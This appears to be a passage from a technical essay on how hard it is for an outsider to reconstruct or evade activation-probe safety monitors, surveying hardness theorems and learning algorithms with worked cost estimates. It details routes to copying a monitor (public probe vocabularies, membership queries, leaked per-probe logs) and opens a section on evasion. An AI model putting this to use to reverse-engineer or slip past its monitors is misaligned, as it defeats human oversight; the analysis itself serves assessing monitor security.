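An attacker can encrypt thousands of random bits with the public key and label each ciphertext with the bit it hides. If an intersection of halfspaces can carry out decryption, these are labelled examples of such an intersection. An efficient learner could use them to learn to predict the bit behind a new ciphertext, which would break the encryption.

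Klivans and Sherstov showed that about *n*^ε halfspaces are enough to decrypt a system designed by Oded Regev, where *n* is the number of entries and ε is any fixed positive number. With 4,096 entries, *n*^ε is 64 for ε = 1/2 and 8 for ε = 1/4. The theorem describes what happens as *n* grows but does not specify how large *n* must be, so it does not establish that 8 probes would protect a monitor.

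The security of Regev's system rests on problems about lattices, which are grids of points made by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. One problem is to estimate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in the grid. Long basis vectors can combine into a much shorter one. For example, (10, 7) and (7, 5) are both fairly long, but five copies of the first minus seven copies of the second give (1, 0). Such combinations are easy to find in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions all known algorithms for the problem take exponential time, even when the estimate may be wrong by a factor that grows polynomially with the dimension.

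In 2016 Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz used a different assumption to prove hardness for fewer halfspaces, namely any number that grows faster than log *n*. They assumed that no efficient algorithm can certify that random logical formulas have no solution.

### Daniely and Vardi: rules hidden in pseudorandom bits

Daniely and Vardi proved that learning a conjunction of halfspaces is hard whenever the number of halfspaces grows with *n*, however slowly (written ω(1)). Their proof assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist.

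Such a generator starts with a secret string of bits. It computes each output bit by applying one fixed formula to a few of the secret bits, whose positions are public. It might stretch 1,000 secret bits into a million output bits. The output counts as pseudorandom if no polynomial-time test can reliably tell it from coin flips. Daniely and Vardi require less than cryptographers usually do, since they allow a test an advantage of up to one third.

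The generator becomes a learning problem if each example is a list of positions and its label is the output bit for those positions. The secret string then determines the hidden rule. A learner who could predict the labels of new lists would have found a pattern in bits that are supposed to look random.

The rule is also simple. Each output depends on only a few secret bits, so a fixed number of patterns make it equal to 1. The rule is an OR of these patterns, and each pattern is an AND of conditions. A rule with *q* patterns is the complement of an intersection of *q* halfspaces, so the result covers both kinds of monitor.

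If the generator only XORed the secret bits (output 1 when an odd number of them were 1), an attacker could recover the secret with linear algebra. Benny Applebaum and Shachar Lovett proposed combining an XOR of some bits with a majority vote of others. Daniely and Vardi reported in 2021 that this design resisted all known attacks.

If that particular generator is secure, there is also a lower bound for a fixed number *k* of halfspaces, and learning them takes time at least on the order of *n*^(β*k*), where β is a constant. A conjecture by Applebaum and Lovett allows β = 1/11. The table evaluates the formula for 4,096 entries, ignoring the constants that such bounds omit.

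| Number of halfspaces | *n*^(*k*/11) for *n* = 4,096 |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 5 steps |
| 11 | 4,096 steps |
| 22 | about 17 million steps |
| 33 | about 7 × 10^10 steps |
| 100 | about 7 × 10^32 steps |

For two probes, the bound offers no protection, since reading one activation already takes 4,096 steps. It becomes substantial only with dozens of probes.

The examples in these results have yes/no entries, and in most of the results the distribution can be chosen as part of the proof. Daniely and Vardi also gave the first result for unrestricted learners on a simple, fixed distribution, in which each entry is an independent flip of the same biased coin. That result requires *n*^ε halfspaces.

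### Tiegel: parallel pancakes

Tiegel's hardness result, like Klivans and Sherstov's, is based on lattice problems, but it needs far fewer halfspaces. The construction hides the rule along a single direction in a high-dimensional cloud of points.

For example, let *t* be a point's position along the hidden direction. Flagged points lie at *t* = −√3, 0 and √3, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Unflagged points lie at −1 and 1 with equal probability. In all other directions, both groups follow the same bell curve. The points therefore form thin parallel layers, alternately flagged and unflagged, which is why theorists call this arrangement "parallel pancakes".

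Anyone who knew the direction could separate the groups at once, but without it the usual statistics don't help. In both groups, the averages of *t*, *t*² and *t*³ are 0, 1 and 0, the same as for a standard bell curve. The groups first differ in the average of *t*⁴, which is 3 for flagged points and 1 for unflagged ones. To notice this without knowing the direction, a learner has to examine products of four entries at a time. With more layers, the first difference appears at a higher power. Tiegel uses two groups of *k* layers each, and both match the bell curve in the averages of the first *k* powers of *t*.

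The layers alternate, so the flagged region is not yet an intersection of halfspaces. But a point is flagged exactly when it avoids both unflagged layers, and each of those requirements is a quadratic inequality:

- Not near 1: *t*² − 2*t* + 0.75 ≥ 0, which fails only between 0.5 and 1.5
- Not near −1: *t*² + 2*t* + 0.75 ≥ 0, which fails only between −1.5 and −0.5

Both inequalities are linear in *t* and *t*². If each example lists the products of all pairs of coordinates alongside the coordinates themselves, each inequality becomes a halfspace, and the rule requires a point to lie in both. The data are peculiar, however, because each point's 4,094 entries consist of 89 coordinates and their squares and pairwise products. If activations looked like this, all but 89 of their entries would be redundant.

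This form of the construction gives a bound for one class of learners, described below. A modified form gives a bound for all learners. Suppose no algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can solve the lattice problems in time 2^o(*d*), where *d* is the lattice's dimension and the notation means an exponent that grows more slowly than *d*. Then learning *k* halfspaces takes at least about

*n*^(*c* · *k* / (log *k* + log log *n*))

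steps for some constant *c*, as long as *k* is at most of the order of √*n*. The bound applies even to a learner who wants to do only slightly better than guessing. It rules out polynomial-time learning once *k* grows faster than log log *n*.

With 4,096 entries and base-two logarithms, the fraction multiplying *c* is about 0.6 for three probes, 1.4 for ten and 5.4 for fifty. These figures show how the difficulty grows with the number of probes, but we can't use them to predict how long an attack would take because the theorem doesn't give *c*.

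Tiegel also shows that if lattice algorithms improve but still need time of about 2^(*d*^(1−δ)) for some small δ, polynomial-time learning remains impossible once *k* grows faster than (log *n*)^δ.

The points in this construction also lie some distance from the boundary, so having data with such a margin doesn't by itself let an outsider escape the bound. The bound is close to the running time of earlier algorithms that exploit margins.

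### Learners that use only averages

Some bounds need no unproved assumption because they cover a restricted class of learners. In the statistical query model, the learner receives averages over the whole distribution instead of individual examples. It chooses a function of a point and its verdict, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average with an error of at most τ. For instance, it could obtain the fraction of points that are flagged and have a positive seventh entry. Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² real examples, so a learner that needs a very small τ corresponds to one that needs a very large sample.

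Tiegel proved that learning *k* halfspaces in this model requires either an accuracy of *n*^(−Ω(*k*)) or a number of queries exponential in some power of *n*. The result holds for any *k*, fixed or growing, up to a small power of *n*. Klivans and Sherstov had earlier ruled out efficient learners of this kind only when *k* grows faster than log log *n*.

If the unknown constant in the exponent were 1, two probes and 4,096 entries would require τ of about 6 × 10^−8, or roughly 3 × 10^14 examples. But the constant could be much smaller, and Tiegel did not try to optimise it.

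Many common methods work through averages, including gradient descent on a whole distribution. Daniely and Vardi point out that stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, is outside the statistical-query model because it processes examples one by one. Methods outside the model can be far more powerful. For example, Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, uses individual examples to quickly find which bits enter a hidden XOR, a task that takes exponentially many statistical queries.

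Tiegel's examples are also no harder than the bounds suggest. A polynomial of degree proportional to *k* separates the layers, so the polynomial method learns the examples in time *n*^O(*k*), which is still polynomial for two or three probes.

The table sets out what each result requires.

| Result | Halfspaces | Assumption | Data | Learners it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khot and Saket | 2 | NP ≠ RP | Worst-case points | Polynomial-time learners that output a function of a fixed number of halfspaces |
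| Sherstov | 2 | None | Yes/no entries | Learners that fit a low-degree polynomial |
| Klivans and Sherstov | *n*^ε | Lattice problems take more than polynomial time | Ciphertexts | All polynomial-time learners |
| Daniely and Vardi | Any growing number | Local pseudorandom generators exist | Yes/no entries, chosen distribution | All polynomial-time learners |
| Daniely and Vardi | Fixed *k* | One particular generator is secure | Yes/no entries, chosen distribution | Learners faster than *n*^(β*k*) |
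| Daniely and Vardi | *n*^ε | Local pseudorandom generators exist | Independent flips of a biased coin | All polynomial-time learners |
| Tiegel | More than log log *n* | Lattice problems take exponential time, even for quantum computers | Modified pancakes | All polynomial-time learners |
| Tiegel | Any *k* up to a small power of *n* | None | Pancakes with pairwise products | Efficient statistical query learners |

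### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Another widely used assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part conditions has a solution, and states that no algorithm can solve every formula with *v* variables in time 2^o(*v*). Самойлова (2026) reported in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently disproved it. Both companies published proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

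OpenAI's proof is an algorithm that counts a formula's solutions. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, gives the running time in the machine-checked version as a polynomial factor times

2^O(*v* · (log log *v*)² / √(log *v*))

The exponent grows more slowly than *v*, which is enough for a disproof. The saving appears only at enormous sizes. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms base two, the exponent for a million variables would be about 4*v*, worse than trying every combination. It would not fall below *v* until *v* passed 2^65,536. OpenAI's manuscript has a sharper version that replaces (log log *v*)^2 with log log *v*.

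Lee-Ad Gottlieb and colleagues had used the hypothesis to prove a lower bound for learning polytopes from data with a margin. The bound might still be true, but after the disproof it needs another proof. Because OpenAI's algorithm saves so little time, 3-SAT might still take time 2^(*v*^0.99), for example, and a theorist could try to prove a slightly weaker bound from that assumption.

None of the results in the table assumes the hypothesis. Daniely and Vardi's result is the closest to the new algorithm. Recovering a local generator's secret from its outputs means solving a formula whose conditions each involve a fixed number of bits. OpenAI's algorithm solves such formulas, so it breaks every local generator in less than exponential time. But Daniely and Vardi assume only that polynomial-time attacks fail, and this algorithm is far slower than polynomial. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026),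 a selection of theoretical results that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by 7 October, contains no polynomial-time attack on local generators.

### New attacks on lattice problems

Attacks on lattice problems also improved in 2026. The largest advance was Anthropic's quantum algorithm for "module lattices", which have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the best practical attacks ignore this structure. Anthropic's algorithm exploits it and, for modules of fixed rank, runs in time *d*^O(log *d*), only slightly worse than polynomial, where *d* is the degree of the algebraic structure.

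The assumptions made by Klivans and Sherstov and by Tiegel concern lattices in general, so an algorithm that needs special structure doesn't contradict either. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems built from unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind those systems.

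Two other lines of attack reduce the exponent slightly. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition that ChatGPT wrote at Nigel Smart's prompting, applies the new 3-SAT methods to learning with errors, the task of recovering a hidden vector from linear equations with small random errors. Its main attack is on structured versions in which the hidden vector consists of zeros and ones.

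*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that attacks the unstructured version in time 2^Θ(*d*/log log *d*), where *d* is the length of the hidden vector. The algorithm works when the errors are very small, or when the numbers in the equations are enormous compared with the errors. Regev's link between learning with errors and general lattice problems needs larger errors than the first case allows, and the second case corresponds to much rougher estimates of vector length than those in Tiegel's assumption. Hu's algorithm therefore comes close to the assumption but doesn't refute it. If someone extended it to the remaining cases, Tiegel's main bound would lose its support. The fallback would remain, because *d*/log log *d* is larger than *d*^(1−δ) for any fixed δ > 0 once *d* is large.

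A fast quantum algorithm for general lattice problems would be a more serious threat. In August 2026 Daniel Simon claimed a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which Regev had linked to general lattice problems two decades earlier. PostQuantum (2026), a website on quantum security, described the claim as unverified and its proofs as sketches. If the general lattice problems did fall to such an algorithm, this would undercut Tiegel's theorem even for an outsider with an ordinary computer, because the theorem assumes that quantum computers can't solve them. Learning might still be hard in practice, but the theorem would no longer be a reason to think so.

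OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a new proof that the closest vector problem, which asks for the lattice point nearest to a given target, is hard to approximate within a polynomial factor. This problem is related to the ones Tiegel uses, so the proof gives some support to the assumption but doesn't establish it.

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the other cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results, but they show that long-trusted assumptions can fail suddenly. A monitor whose secrecy depended on such an assumption would face the same risk.

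### The main objection: worst cases

All these theorems concern the worst case. They show that for every efficient learner there is some rule and some source of examples on which it fails. A developer needs the stronger result that learners fail on the developer's own monitor, given the examples an outsider will see.

Cryptographers close this gap by choosing keys at random from a set in which almost every key is hard to find. Developers can't choose probe weights at random because they have to fit them to detect threats or deception, and nothing in that process ensures that the resulting rule is hard to find.

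Most of the theorems also require more halfspaces than a readable rule is likely to have. If each of GAVEL's elements had its own linear probe, its phishing rule would combine two probes at a time. For two or three probes, only the statistical query bound and Daniely and Vardi's bound for fixed *k* apply to learners with any form of output. The first has an unknown constant, and the second gives a lower bound of only a few steps.

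The examples in the proofs are unusual too. Klivans and Sherstov need ciphertexts, Daniely and Vardi mostly need encoded lists of positions, and Tiegel needs layers that match a bell curve in every simple statistic. The theorists designed these data to reveal as little as possible about the rule. Ordinary chatbot traffic isn't designed this way, and an outsider who studies it may find obvious differences between flagged and unflagged activations. The algorithms published in 2026 rely on more favourable conditions, such as a margin. An outsider who can choose which points to test also has more information than the learners in these proofs.

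Researchers have worked for decades without finding a polynomial-time algorithm that learns an intersection of even two halfspaces from arbitrary data, which is a reason to doubt that a fast general method will appear soon. But an outsider attacking one monitor doesn't need a general method, and may know much more than the monitor's verdicts.

GAVEL's vocabulary, for example, is public. An outsider who knows that a rule requires three of the vocabulary's 23 elements has only 1,771 possible rules to consider. If the outsider can also detect all 23 elements in a conversation, about 242 random labelled examples would be enough to find a rule with an error of at most 5%, with 99% probability, by the general bound for a finite set of candidates. The outsider could train a detector for each element separately, as the developer did, and would avoid the credit assignment problem in thousands of dimensions.

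## The case that the rule can be reconstructed

An outsider who doesn't know a monitor's vocabulary needs more than a few hundred verdicts to reconstruct its rule, but still a modest number. That number depends on the VC dimension of the class of possible rules, which is the size of the largest set of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. In the plane, straight lines can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points can be split in all 16 ways. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of halfspaces in the plane is therefore 3, and in *n* dimensions it is *n* + 1.

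For intersections of *k* halfspaces, the VC dimension is at most of order *nk* log *k*, a standard bound that Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, use in one of their proofs. A learner that finds any intersection of *k* halfspaces consistent with all its examples needs on the order of

(1/ε)(*nk* log *k* · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

examples. For 4,096 entries, three probes and an error of 10%, this comes to about 311,000 verdicts if the omitted constant is 1. A log of ordinary traffic could contain that many.

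Finding the rule is the hard part. Three probes have 12,288 weights in total, so trying just ten values for each would mean testing 10^12,288 rules. The known algorithms that avoid this search either take a very long time in the worst case or need favourable data or extra access to the monitor.

### Arbitrary data: guessing a direction

In March 2026, Alman and colleagues published the first algorithm to learn an intersection of two arbitrary halfspaces, from arbitrary data, in less than 2^Ω(*n*) time. Sherstov's bound rules out doing this by fitting a polynomial, so they tackled the credit assignment problem directly. Their algorithm looks for a region where one of the two probes gives the same answer on almost every input. If probe 1 fires almost everywhere in the region, the monitor's verdicts there almost always match probe 2's, and linear programming can find probe 2.

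The algorithm first adds to each point an entry that always equals 1, so it can treat both boundaries as passing through the origin. It then applies a linear transformation that spreads the data about evenly in all directions, and scales every point to length 1. For any given boundary through the origin, at least one point in 4*n* is then at a distance of 1/(2√*n*) or more, where *n* is the number of entries. With 4,096 entries, at least one point in 16,384 is at least 1/128 from the boundary.

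The main part runs as follows:

1. Draw a random direction *g*, in the hope that it leans towards the unknown weights *w*₁ of probe 1.
2. Keep only the points that lie far out along *g*.
3. Take about *n* ln *n* of these points (34,000 for 4,096 entries) and use linear programming to find a halfspace that fits their verdicts.
4. Predict with this halfspace inside the region, and with the majority verdict everywhere else.

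The second step works because a bell curve falls very steeply far from its centre. If *g* leans towards *w*₁, a point on which probe 1 clearly fires gets a small push outward along *g*, which greatly raises its chance of staying in. Such a point is at least *n*^(7/3) times as likely to stay in as one on which probe 1 doesn't fire, or about 268 million times for 4,096 entries.

When most of the points far from probe 1's boundary lie on the side where it doesn't fire, the algorithm keeps the points far out in the direction opposite *g*. Nearly all of them are unflagged, so it predicts "unflagged" there and needs no linear programming.

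Because *w*₁ is unknown, the algorithm can't check in advance whether a direction leans the right way. It instead tries about 2^√*n* directions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, and tests each resulting rule on the data. Even a successful rule is right only slightly more than half the time, because the region holds a tiny share of the points. Boosting, a standard method, then produces an accurate rule by running the learner repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong, and combining the results.

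None of this is practical at the size of a language model. With the constants in the proof, a random direction leans far enough with a probability of about e^(−50√*n* ln *n*). For 4,096 entries, guessing would therefore take about e^26,600 attempts, while 2^*n* is about e^2,839. Guessing takes fewer than 2^*n* attempts only when *n* exceeds about a million. The proof treats *n* as very large, and someone could probably improve its constants.

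With more than two probes, the algorithm looks for a region where every probe's output is nearly constant. Settling the probes one at a time can fail because the region that settles probe 2 is only a tiny part of the region that settled probe 1, and probe 1 may behave differently there. Alman and colleagues therefore require the first direction to lean more strongly. If probe 1 still becomes unsettled, many of the remaining points must lie unusually far from probe 2's boundary, which makes probe 2 easier to settle after a restart. Each restart increases this distance by a logarithmic factor, and the distance cannot exceed 1, so the restarts eventually stop. Because of the restarts, the exponent of the running time contains (log *n*)^O(*k*), which makes the running time doubly exponential in the number of probes, *k*.

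### Data with a margin

Patel and Vempala, whose algorithm appeared a month later, assume that unflagged points keep their distance from the flagged region. Each unflagged activation must fall short of at least one probe's threshold by ρ*R* or more, where *R* is the length of the longest activation. Flagged activations may lie as close to the boundary as they like. The running time is

exp(O(√(*n* log(1/ρ) log *k*)))

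multiplied by a polynomial in *k*, 1/ε and 1/ρ.

This algorithm also guesses a halfspace, but it uses the examples to narrow the choice. It draws a very large batch of flagged examples and a small batch of unflagged ones, then considers every halfspace that contains all of the first batch and none of the second. For three probes, 4,096 entries and a margin of 0.01, the small batch has about 141 examples and the large one has at least 2^223, or about 10^67.

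Usually no halfspace qualifies, because different probes fail to fire on different unflagged examples. But some probe, say probe 1, fails to fire on at least a third of the unflagged examples. The probability that it fires on none of the small batch is at least 3^−141, or about 10^−67, and in that case probe 1 qualifies. The algorithm keeps drawing new batches until this happens.

The examples lie some distance (the margin) from probe 1's boundary, so every halfspace with nearly the same weights also qualifies. The qualifying halfspaces therefore fill a certain minimum volume in the space of possible weights. Most of them could be useless, containing all the flagged points and nearly all the unflagged ones, but a useless halfspace has only a tiny chance of excluding 141 unflagged examples in a row. Patel and Vempala set the batch sizes so that the useless halfspaces that qualify take up less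 volume than the good ones. A qualifying halfspace chosen at random is then probably good, meaning that it cuts off a region where most points are unflagged. Boosting combines such halfspaces into an accurate classifier.

The algorithm therefore uses about 10^67 examples on a problem for which some 311,000 contain enough information.

Real data may have no strict margin, because a few activations can fall arbitrarily close to a boundary. A second version of the algorithm allows this, but its error rises by the share of points that lie just outside the flagged region. It finds a halfspace that cuts off a set of almost entirely unflagged points, labels the whole set "unflagged", and repeats this on the remaining points. The output is an intersection of halfspaces, possibly many more than *k*. This version also works on the "parallel pancakes" that Tiegel used to prove that learning is hard,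 and for large numbers of halfspaces its running time nearly matches the lower bounds.

For a few probes and a large margin, older algorithms have better guarantees. Klivans and Servedio gave two algorithms in 2004, with running times of roughly (*k*/ρ)^(*k* log(1/ρ)) and (log *k*/ρ)^(√(1/ρ) · log *k*). In 2019 Surbhi Goel and Klivans gave one whose running time is polynomial in *n* and *k*^(1/ρ). For two halfspaces, the best known running time is *n*^O(log(1/ρ)), according to *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces Under Factorizable Distributions*. It is still an open question whether an algorithm can learn the intersection of two halfspaces in time polynomial in *n* and 1/ρ.

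### The AI-produced proofs of autumn 2026

The results that OpenAI released in October do not appear to include a faster algorithm. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, and none is about learning halfspaces. The closest concerns the average sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions, which is how often a polynomial rule's verdict changes when one yes/no entry is flipped. Theorists use bounds on this quantity to design learners for uniformly random yes/no data, but not for arbitrary data.

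No faster algorithm seems to have appeared since, judging also by a paper dated 2 November. In *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026) still describe Alman and colleagues' algorithm as the best for arbitrary data and the case of two halfspaces as a major open question. The problem's absence from OpenAI's release is only weak evidence that it is hard. Fortnow notes that the model solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, and we can't tell from the list of successes whether this problem was among the failures.

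### Gaussian and log-concave data

Learning the rule is far easier if the activations are Gaussian, meaning that, after suitable centring and scaling, they follow the same bell curve independently in every direction. Real activations may not fit this description closely.

Suppose a probe fires when a certain entry is at least 1. That entry has a variance of 1 over all the data, but about 0.2 over the points where the probe fires, because those points all lie in one tail of the distribution. In every perpendicular direction, the variance of those points is still 1. A learner can therefore measure the variance of the flagged examples in all directions and find the directions where it is unusually low.

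With three probes, at most three independent directions affect the verdict. Once the learner has found them, it can search by brute force in three dimensions instead of 4,096. Santosh Vempala published an algorithm based on this idea in 2010. Its running time is a polynomial in *n* and *k* multiplied by the smaller of (*k*/ε)^O(*k*) and, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, *k*^(log *k*/ε⁴). The method fails on Tiegel's pancakes because flagged and unflagged points have the same variance in every direction.

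Two years earlier, Klivans, Ryan O'Donnell and Servedio had shown that fitting a polynomial works for Gaussian data in roughly *n*^(log *k*/ε⁴) time. This grows slowly with the number of probes, *k*, but very quickly as the allowed error, ε, shrinks. For three probes and an error of 10%, the exponent is about 11,000.

Log-concave distributions are a broader family that includes Gaussians and points spread evenly over a cube or a ball. The logarithm of the density never curves upward, so the data form a single cluster. Vempala also gave an efficient algorithm for this family, but it requires every boundary to pass through the mean of the data. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that the approach fails without this condition.

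Safety probes will often violate the assumption that the boundary passes through the mean of the data. If the data is log-concave, a boundary through the mean leaves at least 1/e of the points, about 37%, on each side. A threat probe that fires on 5% of conversations must therefore have its boundary well away from the mean.

The November algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues does not need the condition. It learns any yes/no function of a fixed number of halfspaces from polynomially many examples. Its running time is polynomial in *n*, times a factor that grows slightly faster than any polynomial in 1/ε. Even for two halfspaces and error-free labels, the only earlier method for general log-concave data took time *n*^(2^poly(*k*/ε)). If that polynomial were just *k*/ε, the exponent of *n* for three probes and an error of 10% would be about a billion.

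Boosting makes the problem difficult because it gives more weight to misclassified examples, and the reweighted data need not be log-concave even if the original data were. The algorithm therefore divides the space into polynomially many convex regions. In most of them, simple statistics such as means and variances are about the same before and after reweighting. In each of these regions, a low-degree polynomial can predict the verdicts better than chance, and the algorithm combines these predictions into a rule for the whole space. The theorem doesn't specify its polynomial factors, so it doesn't give a running time for any particular monitor.

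It does tolerate some wrong labels, which an outsider may well have. For instance, they might compute activations with a slightly different version of the model, and then no intersection of halfspaces would fit all the verdicts. In this setting, which theorists call agnostic learning, the learner has to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class, even if that rule makes mistakes.

Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, gave the first efficient algorithm for this problem that is proper, meaning that its output is an intersection of *k* halfspaces. Earlier efficient methods produced a large polynomial, which takes more time and storage to use. The algorithm first fits a polynomial to the verdicts, with a penalty for varying in many directions. It then measures how steeply the polynomial changes in each direction,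 averaged over the data, and keeps the steepest directions. Finally, it discards the polynomial and searches for the best halfspaces whose weights lie in the directions it kept.

Allowing wrong labels makes the problem much harder. The running time for *k* halfspaces is

*n*^O(log *k* · log(1/ε)/ε²) + (√(log *k*)/ε)^O(*k*²√(log *k*)/ε^2.5)

and even for a single halfspace, learners that use only averages need at least *n*^Ω(1/ε²) when labels may be wrong. An outsider with the exact activations and an exact all-must-fire monitor doesn't have this problem, because the verdicts then fit an intersection of halfspaces perfectly.

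Results of this kind don't require flat boundaries. *Beyond Multi-Index Models* (2026) describes a learner for intersections of *k* quadratic limits on structured data. It runs in time *n*^O(*k*) times a factor that depends only on *k* and ε.

### Choosing the points to test

Membership queries let a learner avoid the credit assignment problem without assuming anything about the shape of the data. In 1998 Stephen Kwek and Leonard Pitt gave an algorithm that combines random examples with queries and learns an intersection of *k* halfspaces in time polynomial in *n*, *k* and 1/ε. The time also depends, only logarithmically, on how close the examples come to the boundary.

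Queries help because crossing the boundary at any given place usually changes the output of only one probe. The halving trick finds a point on a facet. Unless two facets meet there, the learner can shift the line slightly and halve it again to find another point on the same facet. In *n* dimensions, *n* such points are normally enough to determine the facet. Any unflagged example that the known facets do not exclude then leads to a new facet.

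With 4,096 entries and 20 halvings per point, one facet takes about 82,000 queries and three take about 246,000. A real attack might need more, since small errors in the boundary points can distort the estimate when the points lie close together. The attacker must also be able to query any activation they choose.

Hanneke and colleagues studied a stricter kind of learning, which Valiant described in his original 1984 paper. The learner sees only positive examples, may make queries, and must never label a negative point as positive. This would suit someone trying to evade a safe-region monitor. If "positive" means unflagged, the learner starts from activations that passed and ends with a copy of the monitor that never passes an activation the original would flag. An ordinary PAC learner guarantees only that such mistakes are rare on typical data.

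For a monitor with a single limit, Hanneke and colleagues showed that a polynomial number of examples and queries is enough to learn the rule. Without queries, no number of examples would be enough. For *k* limits, they gave a method that encloses the positive examples in many candidate polytopes and queries every corner of each. If all the corners of a candidate pass, everything inside it passes too, because the safe region is convex. The method needs a manageable number of examples, about 11 billion for three limits and 4,096 entries with the constant set to 1. But the bound on the number of queries has roughly 500 million digits, so for several limits the theorem shows only that learning is possible in principle.

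### A worked comparison

The table evaluates the main formulas for a monitor with *n* = 4,096 entries, *k* = 3 probes, a margin of ρ = 0.01 and an allowed error of ε = 0.1. It uses natural logarithms, sets every unknown constant to 1 and leaves out polynomial factors.

| Algorithm | Data | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alman and colleagues | Any | 2^(√*n* · (log *n*)^*k*) | e^25,500 |
| Patel and Vempala | Margin | exp(√(*n* log(1/ρ) log *k*)) | e^144 |
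| Goel and Klivans | Margin | *k*^(1/ρ) | e^110 |
| Klivans and Servedio, first | Margin | (*k*/ρ)^(*k* log(1/ρ)) | e^79 |
| Klivans and Servedio, second | Margin | (log *k*/ρ)^(√(1/ρ) · log *k*) | e^52 |
| Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio | Gaussian | *n*^(log *k*/ε⁴) | e^91,000 |
| Tikhonov and Vasilyan | Gaussian, labels may be wrong | Sum of two terms, given above | e^7,000 |
| Vempala | Gaussian | (*k*/ε)^*k* | 27,000 |

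Patel and Vempala's worst-case figure of e^144 is about 3 × 10^62 steps, which would take a computer performing 10^18 steps a second around 10^37 years. Vempala's factor of 27,000 multiplies a polynomial in *n*. If that polynomial were *n*³, the total would be about 2 × 10^15 steps, and the same computer would finish in about 0.002 seconds. Both calculations use the same number of probes and entries, so nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption about the data.

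But e^144 is an upper bound for one algorithm, not the time an attack would need, and three older bounds in the table are lower. The bounds aren't strictly comparable, since some leave out logarithmic factors in the exponent and Klivans and Servedio define the margin a little differently. Patel and Vempala's algorithm has the lower bound when there are many probes and the margin is small. For 50 probes and a margin of 0.001, their formula gives e^333, while the lowest of the older three gives about e^1,020.

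These estimates depend as much on the unknown constants as on the formulas. If the constant in Patel and Vempala's exponent were 0.1 instead of 1, e^144 would fall to less than two million. If the exponent in Vempala's bound were 3*k* instead of *k*, 27,000 would rise to 2 × 10^13. Vempala's bound is also guaranteed only if the activations are Gaussian.

An outsider may not need the guarantee of success that the upper bounds provide, since a method without one may still succeed on a particular monitor. They could train a neural network on the monitor's verdicts and test it on fresh ones. If it gets about 10% of them wrong, 1,000 fresh verdicts are enough to measure its error to within about two percentage points.

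### Why labels for each concept make learning easy

The developer of a monitor that fires only when all its probes fire can avoid the hard problem by training each probe on its own labels. The combined rule can be wrong only where at least one probe is wrong, so if each of three probes has an error rate of at most ε/3, the combined error rate is at most ε.

Reconstructing a probe need not be harder when the activations have thousands of entries. The perceptron, a method from the 1950s, starts with all weights at zero and adds or subtracts each example it gets wrong. If the examples have length at most 1 and a boundary through the origin separates them with a margin of ρ, it makes at most 1/ρ² corrections. With a margin of 0.01, it makes at most 10,000 corrections per probe, however many entries the activations have.

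The developer knows from the separate labels which probes should not fire on each unflagged example, so there is no credit assignment problem. Alman and colleagues' algorithm has to make an enormous number of random guesses to find a small region where it has this information about one probe.

Chen and colleagues trained the Safety Polytope without such labels. Their method wasn't guaranteed to succeed, but it found fairly accurate rules, which suggests that real data can be easier to learn from than the worst case. That result doesn't measure how well an outsider could copy a finished monitor, because the training labels came from judgements about safety, and there may be no polytope that fits them exactly.

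The developer's advantage over an outsider lasts only while the individual probe results stay private. If an all-must-fire monitor's logs record which probes fired on each unflagged conversation, and those logs leak, anyone who also has the activations could fit the probes one by one. Explaining an alarm from such a monitor reveals nothing new, because an alarm already means that every probe fired. In a safe-region monitor, an explanation that names the broken limits gives the outsider individual results that the alarm alone would not reveal.

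## The case that evasion does not require reconstruction

An evader needs to find only one unflagged point, so a proof that nobody can learn a monitor's whole rule does not establish how hard evasion is.

An evader needs an unflagged point close to what they originally wanted. A request for a bread recipe would pass the monitor but wouldn't help them. Theorists therefore give the evader a target, which is the point they would use if there were no monitor, and a penalty for moving away from it. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) sets up the problem this way for spam filters. A spammer's target is the email with the best sales pitch, and every word the spammer removes or disguises weakens the pitch.

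Their evader starts with one flagged and one unflagged example and can submit any other point for a verdict. The cost of a point *h* is

cost(*h*) = *c*₁|*h*₁ − *a*₁| + … + *c*ₙ|*h*ₙ − *a*ₙ|

where *a* is the target and *c*ᵢ is the price of changing entry *i* by one unit. This is called a weighted ℓ1 cost. The evader succeeds by finding an unflagged point that costs at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible cost, so ε is now a tolerance on cost and not an error rate. An efficient method needs a number of queries that is polynomial in *n*, the number of entries.

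### A single linear classifier

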